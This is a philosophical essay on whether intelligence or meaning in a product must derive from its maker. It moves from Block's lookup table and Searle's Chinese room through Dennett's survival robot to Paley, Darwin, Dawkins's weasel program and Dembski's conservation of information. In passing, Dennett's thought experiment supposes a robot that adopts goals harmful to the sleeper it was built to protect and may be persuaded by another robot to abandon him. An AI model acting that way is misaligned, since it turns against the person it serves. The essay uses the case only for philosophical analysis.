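Eliezer Yudkowsky's "GAZP vs. GLUT" (2008) is mainly about consciousness, but it also deals with where a giant lookup table, or "GLUT", would come from. He argued that anyone who imagines such a table has to ask what process produced it. A table that replies sensibly in every possible conversation would be an incredible coincidence if nothing had selected its entries, so whatever selected them must explain the sensible replies.

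In Block's story, the machine's good replies come from its programmers, who would have to do an enormous amount of thinking. A person in one conversation has to find perhaps fifty good replies, but the programmers have to find them for every conversation that could happen, and nearly all of those never will. The machine does almost no work when the judge talks to it, because the programmers have already done far more than one conversation requires.

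Tracing the table back to its source therefore explains why the replies are good. Whether it also shows where the intelligence is depends on the step at which somebody found those replies. A recorded pun traces back to a programmer who considered that very conversation and thought of the reply, so it is natural to say that the wit was his. The pupil's teachers and parents may explain very well why she is good at arithmetic, but she worked out 17 × 8 herself.

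If tracing always moved the intelligence back to its source, as a defender of the conservation principle might insist, it couldn't stop at the programmers. They had parents and teachers too, and nobody thinks the pun belongs to a programmer's mother. If credit always passed from effects to their causes, it would keep moving back until it reached causes with no intelligence at all, and we couldn't call anyone witty.

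Block mentioned a way of filling in the table that makes the puns harder to trace to anyone. The programmers might use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. If they ran the theory on a computer and printed the results without reading them, nobody would have thought of any of the puns. The table would be as mindless as before. Whether anyone deserved credit for the puns would depend on whether a detailed enough simulation of Aunt Bertha could be witty, or could only calculate what a witty woman would have typed.

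## The rule book and the survival robot: whether derived meaning is genuine

Block's programmers wrote down every reply in advance. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined a system whose programmers had written only rules for producing replies, and argued that it would understand nothing either. He was attacking what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

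His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

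### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Without his knowledge, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. After a while the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories.

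Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would understand no Chinese, because it would have nothing that he lacked in the room. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means four. In his terms, it has a syntax (a way of arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

In the version that Scientific American (1990) published, the rules come in "a rule book in English", which somebody has to write. Suppose the symbol for "burned" looks to Searle like a gate, the one for "eat" like a ladder and the one for "no" like a fork. One rule might be to hand back a fork whenever there is a gate in the story and a ladder in the question. The rule's author knew what all three symbols mean and that people seldom eat burned hamburgers. Without that knowledge, the author would have had no reason to choose the fork. The book therefore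 stores some of its author's understanding of Chinese in a form that a person who knows no Chinese can use. Searle is rather like the navigator with his logarithms, except that the navigator knows the figures stand for numbers.

If the rules are general enough, the man will produce answers that nobody composed, so we can't credit each answer to an author, as we could with the lookup machine. But he does only clerical work. The people who wrote the rules supplied the clever part, much as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA, so it seems fair to call the room's intelligence derived.

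A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the book, the symbols and the scratch paper. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics say the man would then contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which.

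This doesn't fully refute the reply. A woman's brain can work out how far away a cup is from the slightly different images in her two eyes, even if she knows no geometry, so something in her can do what she can't. Searle could say that her brain doesn't understand geometry either, but the example suggests that we can't find out everything that goes on in a man by asking him what he understands. However, the critics credit the larger system with understanding mainly because its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what they and Searle disagree about.

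### The thirsty lawn and the French sentence

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, used thirst to explain what sort of meaning symbols have. If he says truly that he is thirsty, he has a desire to drink, and that desire is about drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks. This is original intentionality, which he usually called "intrinsic". If he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is using a figure of speech. He called this "as-if" intentionality and stressed that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all. But if he says that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally. The sentence's intentionality is derived, because it has that meaning only through French speakers' use of it, and the same letters could have meant something else or nothing.

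The words in a book have derived meaning, and so do maps and portraits. Searle insisted that this sort of meaning is real. He held that the symbols in a computer have it too, but that they mean something only to the people who write the programs and read the results, not to the computer.

He thought that people who ignore the difference between real and as-if intentionality find minds everywhere. He quoted a pharmacology journal that called the digestive tract "a highly intelligent organ" with a "decision making ability". A falling stone also behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule about how fast to fall.

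### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett doubted that anything has original intentionality, and argued against it in his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error and Intentionality". He began with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state, Q, which means roughly "this is a US quarter". The machine can make mistakes, because a metal slug of the right size and weight will also put it into Q.

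Then somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same metal stock as the US quarter, and ordinary drinks machines couldn't tell quarter-balboas made between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. If a Panamanian company installs the machine to accept quarter-balboas, Q comes to mean "this is a quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the machine has changed. A US quarter that puts the machine into Q now counts as a slug.

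Dennett thought that the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would be correct if the company had chosen the machine to accept those coins, even if its counter still showed the 1,435,792 coins it had accepted in America. If the machine had reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance would mean nothing until someone found a use for the machine.

A believer in original intentionality can accept all this. On this view, the machine's states mean whatever people use them to mean, and if people's purposes leave the meaning open, there is nothing more to find out. Dennett described the example of a machine accepting a slug to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artefacts.

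Dennett disagreed with Fodor and Searle about people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then moves him, without telling him, to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, which look just like them. When he sees a schmorse, he may be wrongly thinking "horse" or, for the first time, rightly thinking "schmorse". Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about which thought he is having, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett said that we can only interpret Jones as we interpret the drinks machine, by asking what his states are for, and that sometimes this question has no definite answer.

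### The robot and the sleeper

To persuade people that they are like the machine, Dennett asked his readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could fix it in one well-chosen place, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move like an animal.

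Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans for finding energy and avoiding danger. Other sleepers may have built robots too, so it must judge when to compete or ally with them. It will set itself goals you never thought of. Some may take a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. To do all this, it would have to monitor its own internal states, and it could report on them, so it would probably do well in a conversation test like Turing's.

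Dennett used the robot in an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the states of an artefact can have only derived meaning, because people made it for their own ends.
2. Then the robot never really plans or decides anything, however sophisticated it becomes, because you built it to keep you alive.
3. We also exist because we served other ends. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, which spread when the bodies that carry them live and reproduce.
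4. So our meanings are derived too.

People often pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, but this doesn't distinguish us from the robot, which may also come to pursue aims that do nothing for you.

Genes can't think, and Dennett agreed that they "could not be more stupid", but he said the source of meaning is natural selection, which can favour a trait for a reason that nobody has in mind. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they thump. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone, but it now does a thumb's job so well that we can tell what it is for.

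If Dennett is right, derived meaning doesn't have to come from something with at least as much meaning. The professor who speaks into the candidate's earpiece knows the answers, and the people who wrote the rule book know Chinese. But Dennett traced our own meanings to natural selection, a process with no mind, whereas a defender of the conservation principle would want them to come from a mind at least as good as ours.

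### Four verdicts on the robot

The philosophers in this dispute disagree about the robot more than they do about books:

| Philosopher | The robot | A book |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Its states have derived meaning, as genuine as ours | Derived meaning |
| Searle | It only behaves as if it had plans, if all it does is run a program | Derived meaning, which is real but depends on writers and readers |
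| Fodor | Its states have only the meaning its makers and users give them | Derived meaning, from people's intention to communicate their thoughts |
| Dretske | Derived meaning at first, but learning can give some of its states original meaning | Derived meaning only, because a book never learns |

Dennett accepted that our meanings are derived and didn't think this was bad news. He wrote that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, because the meaning of the items depends on their part in a larger scheme of purposes. This doesn't commit him to saying that the paper thinks. A person who remembers the list can go to another shop if the first is shut, and so could the robot, but the paper can't do anything with what is written on it.

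Dennett's view implies that some of our thoughts have no precise meaning. He imagined people who say "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When we show them acetylene, they call it glug too. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" meant only methane or any gas of that general kind. Dennett held that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. This is harder to believe about one's own thoughts than about "glug", because most people assume that they know exactly what they mean. Dennett had to say that they can be wrong about this.

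### Searle and Fodor on natural selection

Searle would deny that natural selection gives our thoughts their meaning. He accepted that evolution produced our brains, and he held that brains cause thoughts in the same natural way that stomachs digest food. But he held that Darwin had removed purpose from biology. On this view, plants that happen to turn their leaves to the sun tend to survive and so become more common, but they don't turn their leaves in order to survive.

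On this view, even the function of a heart depends on what people value. Searle wrote that if people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, they would say that hearts are for thumping and that the noisiest heart is the best. Many biologists would find this hard to accept, since they think they discovered what hearts are for. But if functions depend on values, Searle can say that evolution explains why we have minds without giving them a purpose from which their meanings could derive. Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, held that consciousness creates observer-dependent facts but does not itself depend on observers.

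Searle would also reject the first step of Dennett's argument, because he never held that a manufactured thing can have only derived meaning. He thought that if engineers built a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, it could obviously think, and he left open whether a machine with a quite different chemistry could think too. So his argument doesn't support the idea that a product's intelligence must belong to its maker.

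Searle's objection to the robot is that it runs on a program. Some critics of the Chinese room had suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and legs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot with the rule book. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back make the legs move, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. If this argument works against an ordinary robot, it works equally well against one that has looked after a sleeper for three hundred years. Dennett's story is therefore most effective against people who think the robot's meanings are derived because of its purpose.

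Searle's own view has a different weakness. He said a machine could understand only if it had the same "causal powers" as a brain, but he couldn't say what those powers were and left biologists to find out. He pointed out that a computer simulation of lactation produces no milk. But a computer simulation of someone doing a sum does produce a correct answer. Searle assumed that understanding is more like milk than like the answer to a sum, and his critics assume the opposite.

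Fodor agreed with Searle that natural selection can't do what a designer does, but for a different reason. In *Against Darwinism*, he used the example of frogs, which snap at flies but also at lead pellets tossed at them. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing in a frog's world is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small, dark, moving things will eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring. Selection can't favour one over the other, so it can't be what makes a state in the frog's brain mean "fly". Human breeders don't pose this problem. A commenter on *another historian criticises fapp* quotes an essay in which Fodor pointed out that breeders have minds, so you can ask them which trait they are breeding for.

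Someone who thinks selection settles what the frog's state means could reply that frogs survived because flies are nourishing, not because flies are dark. Dennett agreed that the frog's state has no perfectly definite meaning, but thought the same was true of our own states.

Fodor wanted our thoughts to have definite meanings, so he needed another source for them. He proposed that it lies in how errors depend on correct uses. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse may say "horse". She wouldn't do so unless the word were already connected with horses, but she would say it of horses even if cows never fooled her. According to Fodor, that is why the word means "horse" and not "horse or cow". Dennett asked how Fodor could know that it didn't mean "horse or anything that looks like one". Fodor's proposal is also about what causes a state, not who built the thing that has it. If the robot's errors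 depended on its correct responses in the same way, it is hard to see why its states wouldn't have original meaning too.

### Corkscrews and hearts

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argued that Dennett had misunderstood how natural selection works. When people say that a computer's intentionality is derived, Nanay wrote, they mean that the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. To claim that our intentionality is derived in the same way, Dennett has to show that natural selection is enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do.

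One doubt comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only eliminates organisms and creates nothing. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her daughter inherits the mutation and would have done so even if the brother had survived, so his death doesn't explain why the daughter has it. Others reply that selection over many generations does help explain complicated traits. An eye needs many small changes, and each is more likely to be added to the earlier ones if selection has already made those common.

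Nanay's other objection applies even if that reply succeeds. A manufacturer designs a type of corkscrew to open bottles, so any corkscrew of that type has the function of opening bottles. Selection never acted on your heart, only on your ancestors' hearts. Their history can give your heart a function only if it is the same type of thing as theirs, and Dennett needs a way of deciding what counts as the same type:

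- He can't say that they have the same function, because function is what he is trying to explain.
- Appearance won't do, since a fish's heart looks very different from a bird's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Nor will descent, since an eagle's wing is descended from an amphibian's foreleg and isn't a foreleg.

Nanay argued that counting only recent ancestors still relies on function. The eagle's eyes are the same type of thing as the ancient amphibian's, so "recent" has to reach further back for eyes than for wings. In his view, the only reason for this difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job but began to favour forelimbs for a different one.

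If this is right, our meanings aren't derived in the same sense as a computer's. Nanay added that it doesn't follow that computers can't think. His standard also suits a corkscrew or a simple program better than it suits the survival robot. Your design explains why the robot is supposed to keep you alive, but not why, in 2250, one of its internal states is supposed to warn of floods in a valley you never heard of.

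### Meaning that comes from learning

Fred Dretske, another philosopher whom Dennett criticised, thought that a system could acquire original meaning by learning. A ringing doorbell normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button, but if a short circuit makes it ring, it doesn't indicate anything about the button. We can call that ring a false alarm only because people gave the bell the job of announcing callers. Dretske was looking for states that have a job nobody gave them.

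Suppose the robot has been caught in several floods, each of which began with a low rumble, and has learned to climb to higher ground whenever it detects that sound. The state that responds to the rumble now has the function of indicating floods, because it came to control the robot's legs as a result of indicating them. If a passing lorry triggers that state, the robot has made a mistake. The designer knew nothing about the rumble, so he can't have set the standard that makes this a mistake.

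Dretske told Dennett that people could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. AlphaZero might be such an artefact, since its network came to respond to chess concepts that nobody had given it, although Dretske was not discussing such programs. The rule book doesn't qualify, because using the book never changes it.

Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned. While the robot is still learning, the state has no settled function, so the lorry can't yet cause a mistake. But learning has no clear end point. Dretske's account also has trouble with what animals can do without learning. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which it can't have learned to do. Dretske accepted that, on his account, there are no innate concepts or beliefs.

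Dennett pressed him on this point. If trial and error during one life can give a state its job, he argued, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. Dretske could reply that learning happens to the very individual that has the state, while selection happened to its ancestors. This seems important if we want to know whether a robot's achievements are its own, though it is less clear that it matters to what its states mean. (Any theory that ties meaning to a history must also deal with a duplicate that has no history, a later case.)

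### From meaning to intelligence

Even if the robot's meanings are all derived, its intelligence may not be. Getting a purpose from someone else doesn't mean that someone else did the thinking, as with the student whose teacher set the problem. Suppose the robot comes to a river too deep to wade and builds a raft from fallen trees. You are asleep, and the engineers died centuries ago without thinking of a raft. They supplied the robot's methods of planning, much as the rule book's writers supplied its rules. But the writers had to know what the Chinese symbols meant before they could write a useful rule, whereas the engineers didn't have to know about the river, because the robot found out about it and the trees for itself.

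Searle could answer that the robot understands nothing, so it has no intelligence of its own. Even then, it would be wrong to call the intelligence behind the raft derived. The Chinese room's answers depend on people who knew Chinese, but nobody else had understood the plan for the raft. The raft would show competence without understanding, rather than somebody else's understanding.

In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett discussed a critic who in 1868 thought it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought Darwin had discovered exactly that. He added that Turing had similarly discovered that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett used both ideas to explain how creatures that understand reasons could come from processes that don't.

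Searle rejected Dennett's use of Turing because he didn't think any amount of calculation would add up to understanding. But he accepted what Dennett took from Darwin, because he too thought evolution had produced minds without having a mind itself. On this point, at least, both disagreed with the conservation principle.

The survival robot is a harder case than the drinks machine for anyone who thinks that its states get all their meaning from your purposes. The drinks machine got a new meaning in Panama because its new owner had a use for it, but a robot that another robot has persuaded to stop protecting you may have no new owner. On this view, its new plans must be malfunctions or meaningless, however detailed and successful they are. People who use contraception have also stopped doing what their genes "built" them to do, and few of us would say that their plans for the future are a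 malfunction.

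## Paley's watch and the weasel program: design without a designer

Dennett and Searle both accepted that evolution, which has no mind, produced minds. Half a century before Darwin published his theory, the English clergyman William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that such a thing was impossible. He imagined finding a watch on a heath, and argued that somebody must have designed it because its spring, chain and wheels work together so well to tell the time. He saw parts equally well suited to their purposes in plants and animals. One of his examples was the lens in a fish's eye, which has to be much rounder than a land animal's because light bends less when it enters an eye from water than from air.

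Paley argued that when means suit an end, as in a watch or an eye, a mind must have intended that end. He did not claim that the watch or the eye thinks. Like Descartes's causal rule, his argument requires a cause adequate to explain the effect. It would apply to human minds too, since a brain is at least as well arranged as an eye.

### A watch that makes watches

Unlike animals, watches don't reproduce. To deal with this difference, Paley supposed that his watch contained moulds, files and lathes, and that its movements produced another watch like itself. He thought anyone who discovered this would only admire the designer more.

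Paley granted that the first watch in some sense made the second, but only as a stream grinds corn. The stream supplies the force, while the result depends on how somebody arranged the mill, and nobody would say that the stream built the mill. In his view, whoever designed the first watch really made every watch descended from it, and had only exchanged one set of tools for another.

Paley compared a long line of watches to a chain. A chain of ten links can't hold itself up, and neither can a chain of a thousand. Adding links brings it no closer to supporting itself, so an endless chain couldn't either. Likewise, an endless line of watches would have no first watch to explain, but every watch would still have a design, and we couldn't explain that design by pointing to the watch that produced it.

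Paley conceded that going further back would help if the difficulty shrank at every step, because we can suppose that an endless series reaches the limit it keeps approaching. He thought the watches were not such a series, and he was right about watches that make exact copies, since the design stays the same from one watch to the next. But if each watch ran a little better than its parent, tracing the line backwards would lead to simpler and simpler watches, with less to explain each time. Paley would then have asked what caused the improvements, and he knew of no cause except a watchmaker.

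### Hume on trees and spiders

David Hume had already written a reply in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. One speaker, Philo, says that the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than a watch or a knitting-loom, so it more probably grew from something like a seed. Another, Demea, asks how order could come from anything that doesn't perceive the order it gives.

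Philo answers that this happens all the time. A tree gives order to the tree that grows from its seed, without knowing anything about that order. An animal does the same for its offspring, and a bird for its nest. Anyone who replies that this order must ultimately come from design is assuming what he set out to prove. Philo adds that we see reason arise from reproduction every day, and never the reverse. Every watchmaker, for example, began as an embryo that could design nothing. He says that on a planet of spiders, the belief that an enormous spider spun the universe from its belly would seem as natural as the belief in an intelligent designer seems to us.

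If the conservation principle is meant as a lesson from experience, this is a serious objection to it, because in our experience minds regularly come from things that can't yet think. But Philo doesn't explain where the tree's order came from, and he doesn't claim to. The tree got its order from another tree, so Paley could compare it to the watch that makes watches. Philo says we have no data for any theory of the world's origin, and he admits that the steps in his own argument are "wide".

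### What selection adds to a copy

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin described natural selection, a process that can improve living things without a designer. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variations, and that these variations affect how many offspring survive.

Suppose that one fish in a thousand has a slightly rounder lens and sees its prey more clearly. Such fish leave 5 percent more surviving offspring than the others, and their offspring inherit the lens. The ratio of round-lensed fish to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 999 to 1 after about 280 generations. Selecting one variant in a thousand amounts to about ten bits of information. Fish with flatter lenses caught less food because of how light bends in water, so the rounder lens spread without any fish knowing optics.

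This change also makes the next one more likely to be useful. Suppose a further improvement turns up in one fish in a million and helps only those with the rounder lens. At the start, about one fish in a billion would have both. Once nearly all the fish have the rounder lens, almost every fish with the further improvement can benefit from it.

The stream that turns Paley's mill doesn't change how the mill is built. But if mills had offspring that differed slightly, and the ones that ground the most corn had the most offspring, the stream would help to shape the wheel. A line of descent can therefore be the kind of series that Paley said would reduce the difficulty, one whose members get simpler the further back we go.

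Natural selection can't explain the first thing that reproduced, because there was no competition between variants before then. How it arose is still an open question, but it could have been far simpler than a fish and didn't need eyes.

### MacKenzie's complaint

In 1868, the critic R. B. MacKenzie complained that Darwin thought "Absolute Ignorance" fully qualified to take the place of "Absolute Wisdom" (quoted in Dennett, 2009). Dennett accepted the charge. He calls what MacKenzie found absurd "competence without comprehension" (Renaud, 2012).

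MacKenzie's objection assumes that whatever produces a good design must understand it, which is the point in dispute. Natural selection improves designs with no understanding at all, whereas the students in Lille who improved the wheel had at least a rough idea of what they were doing.

Dennett wanted to go further. In an address reproduced by The Information Philosopher, he compared MacKenzie's scorn to that of people who reject "strong AI", the view Searle attacked. According to a Big Think talk on the same theme, comprehension is an effect of many competences, although most people think it is their source. This claim doesn't follow from Darwin's theory alone, which Searle also accepted.

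### METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL

People who doubt that selection can produce complicated things often compare it to a monkey at a typewriter. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins described a small computer program he wrote to show what is wrong with the comparison. The program's target was a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces.

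With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings of 28 characters, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Specifying one of them takes about 133 bits. A monkey typing a million random strings a second would need about 4 × 10²⁶ years, on average, to type the right one.

Dawkins's program used cumulative selection. He did not publish all his settings, but a typical reconstruction works like this:

1. The program starts with 28 random characters.
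2. It makes 100 copies. In each copy, every character has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a random one.
3. It compares each copy with the target and keeps the one with the most characters in the right place.
4. It makes 100 copies of that one, and continues until a copy matches the target.

The starting string usually has about one correct character. When half the characters are correct, each copy has only about a 1.3 percent chance of gaining one without losing another, but among 100 copies there is nearly a three-in-four chance that at least one will do so. Progress slows towards the end, and the last character alone takes about twenty generations. By my own calculation, the whole process averages roughly 80 generations, or 8,000 copies. Dawkins reported runs of 43, 64 and 41 generations.

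The program is fast because it gets credit for each correct character, whereas the monkey gains nothing from a string that is nearly right. A burglar can quickly open a combination lock for the same reason if each dial clicks at the correct number.

Dawkins admitted that the program is misleading in one important way, because he fixed the target in advance and evolution has no distant goal. A string with fourteen correct characters is still gibberish, and it survives only because the program compares it with the target phrase. Natural selection preserves a half-developed eye only if it is useful to the animal that has it, however closely it resembles a finished one. The program shows how much faster cumulative selection is than single-step selection, but not that living things have useful intermediate stages.

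The weasel program is also a poor example of a product that exceeds its maker, because Dawkins had typed in the exact answer. The result was therefore derived, by the same test we used for Block's lookup machine.

Other evolutionary programs have no stored answer. In the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, Roy asked how programmers could smuggle into a program something they don't know. Another contributor gave the example of the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the shortest network connecting a set of points. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, three sides give a network of length 3, and the two diagonals give 2.83. The shortest network has two extra junctions inside the square and a length of 2.73. A programmer can tell the program to prefer shorter networks without knowing where the junctions should go. The same instruction works for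 every set of points, although the answer differs.

### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, are prominent in the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show evidence of a designing mind. They think that programs like Dawkins's support their side. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they proposed a way to measure how much help a search receives. If a blind search succeeds with probability p, and a search that uses information about the problem succeeds with probability q, the "active information" is

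I₊ = log₂(q/p)

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each, which has 100,000 combinations. Someone who tries eight of them has 8 chances in 100,000. If he knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and he has 8 chances in 3,125. That is 32 times better, so the hint supplies log₂ 32 = 5 bits of active information, one for each wheel. A false hint makes the active information negative, as when he believes that all the digits are odd and so never opens the lock.

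Eight thousand blind guesses would find the weasel program's target phrase with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻³⁷, while the program finds it more than half the time within 8,000 copies. By the formula, the program's active information is therefore about 119 bits, which came from comparing the copies with the phrase Dawkins supplied.

Dembski and Marks concluded that evolutionary algorithms do not create new information. They have a reasonable point about programming. According to *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, these algorithms generally give satisfactory results only after much tuning and on problems with suitable properties. Whether we can conclude anything about nature from this depends on a second step in their argument.

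### The search for a search

If a good search needs information, someone or something has to find one. Dembski claimed in *The conservation of information* that finding a good search takes at least as much information as finding the original target.

Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert later proved a general theorem about this. *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) explains that the theorem treats a search as a list of probabilities, one for each place where it might end. Some lists favour the target and others avoid it. Averaged over all possible lists, weighted equally, the chance of hitting the target is p, the same as for a blind guess. The theorem is that at most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more.

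Suppose a fraction f of the searches succeed with probability at least q. They contribute at least f × q to the average success probability, which is p, so f can't be more than p/q.

For example, suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. At most one search in 512 can have an even chance or better, so finding such a search takes at least nine bits of information. A search with even odds leaves one more bit to chance, for a total of at least ten, the number needed to pick the right box directly.

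Dembski (2026), in *The Universe Doesn’t Do Charity*, gives a more informal version, which he calls "offloading". If you have a million dollars because Alice gave it to you, Alice must have had at least a million. If Bob gave it to her, so must he. Dembski expresses the same idea with an inequality from probability theory:

P(E) ≥ P(F) × P(E|F)

Here E is what we want to explain, F is the proposed explanation, and P(E|F) is the probability of E if F is true. If it rains on one day in ten, and rain always makes the pavement wet, the pavement must be wet on at least one day in ten. Dembski concludes that if F makes an improbable E likely, then F is equally improbable and must be explained too.

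The inequality is correct, but P(E) has to take every possible cause of E into account. For the weasel phrase, Dembski uses 1 in 10⁴⁰, the probability that blind typing would produce it. If selection is common in nature, the overall probability of a good adaptation may be far higher than the probability of getting one blindly, just as a wet pavement is not improbable in a rainy country. We can't use the inequality to work out how common selection is.

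### Does nature pick its searches blindly?

The theorem about searches depends on a similar assumption, that all searches are equally likely to begin with. Olle Häggström's 2007 reply to Dembski, which Lutz cites, is titled "Uniform Distribution is a Model Assumption". Dembski and his co-authors also considered non-uniform distributions, but Felsenstein and English argue that this makes little difference, because the collection includes so many searches unlike anything organisms do. Most of these searches ignore fitness, and some seek out the least fit organisms.

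Felsenstein and English illustrate this with an imaginary bug that has 1,000 bases of DNA. Each base can change to any of three others, so the bug has 3,000 neighbouring sequences. It moves to the fittest neighbour if that is fitter than its present sequence. Suppose the target is the single fittest sequence. The bug can reach it in one step from any of its 3,000 neighbours, or start there, so a single step makes success 3,001 times as likely as a blind guess. That is more than 11 bits of active information, however the fitnesses are arranged.

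English also tested the bug in simulations on a "white-noise" surface, where the fitness of each sequence is random and unrelated to that of its neighbours. The bug typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98 percent of all others, but there are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences, so around 10⁵⁹⁸ would still be fitter. The example shows that a process can be far better than the average search without anyone choosing it, but an organism on a white-noise surface would soon get stuck.

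Felsenstein and English point out that a population only has to survive as it evolves, not find the best possible sequence. Many different solutions may be good enough. Bats, birds and insects, for example, all fly with different kinds of wings. Still, selection can build complicated organs only if real fitness surfaces are shaped so that small changes often lead to further improvements.

### How smooth are real fitness surfaces?

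Dembski has argued that a mountain with a gradual path to the top may itself be improbable. The Panda's Thumb's *Conservation of arguments* (2025) replies that this would be true only if all possible surfaces were equally likely. On a white-noise surface, changing one base would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence, which in a human would change about 2.25 billion sites.

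*Dembski's argument in Chicago* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) compares real mutations to typing errors. We can still read "to be or not to de", though not a sentence in which every letter has changed. Likewise, a protein often still works after a change to one of its amino acids, the units that make it up.

On a white-noise surface, every gene would also interact strongly with every other. Yet a mutation that affects earwax generally does little to the kidneys. *Conservation of arguments* explains this by physics, since forces tend to weaken with distance, and processes in different parts of the body happen at different places and times. Because physics already limits these interactions, nobody had to design the surface separately for earwax.

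These are good reasons to think that real surfaces are much smoother than white noise. But they come from physics and the known effects of mutations, not from a survey of measured surfaces, so they don't prove that there is a gradual path to every organ. Biologists have to investigate that case by case, and the theorem can't settle it because it contains no facts about organs.

Dembski published a long monograph on his argument in 2025. His summary, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, presents conservation of information as a law about what can't happen, comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. A contributor to Roy's thread, who had made the smoothness argument earlier, complained that the monograph attacked the claim that all fitness surfaces are smooth. He had claimed only that many are much smoother than white noise, so showing that some processes are not smooth doesn't answer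 him.

A 2026 paper by Ewert and Douglas Axe at least addresses a biological question, arguing that the way RNA sequences map onto structures has limited benefit for evolution. *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, a critic's review on the same forum, dismissed it, partly because it starts from Dembski's principle. That is not a reason to ignore its argument about RNA, but even if the argument is correct, it would not show that selection can't work on other fitness surfaces.

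### Where the information comes from

Dembski and his critics agree on more than their tone suggests. Dembski (2022) wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) pointed out that, if so, selection transfers information from the fitness surface into the genotype, which means it works. In a passage from "Life's Conservation Law" that *No Evo Challenge from Dembski* quotes, Dembski and Marks wrote that they were challenging the claim that evolution creates information from scratch, not common descent, gradual evolution or the possibility that selection is evolution's main mechanism.

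The fish's lens is a good example of such a transfer. Its shape reflects how light bends in water, which was there before the fish, so someone who knew nothing about water could learn something about it by studying the lens. If "creating information" means producing a suitable lens without any contribution from the surroundings, natural selection doesn't do that, and Darwin never said it did.

The comparison with money is misleading, however, because the amount of information in living things can grow without the environment losing any. Alice is a million dollars poorer after her gift, but water bends light just as it did before there were fish. Squid evolved round lenses separately in the same seas, and they had no less information available to them.

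More importantly, water isn't intelligent. Dembski describes a television discussion in which Eugenie Scott, a defender of evolution, compared natural selection to a technician who whites out a monkey's typing mistakes. He asked how the technician knew enough Shakespeare to recognise them. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, and it applies to the weasel program too. But in water, fish with worse lenses catch less food whether or not anyone knows what a good lens looks like. So even if information always has a source, the source need not be intelligent, and a law of conservation of information would not imply that intelligence is conserved.

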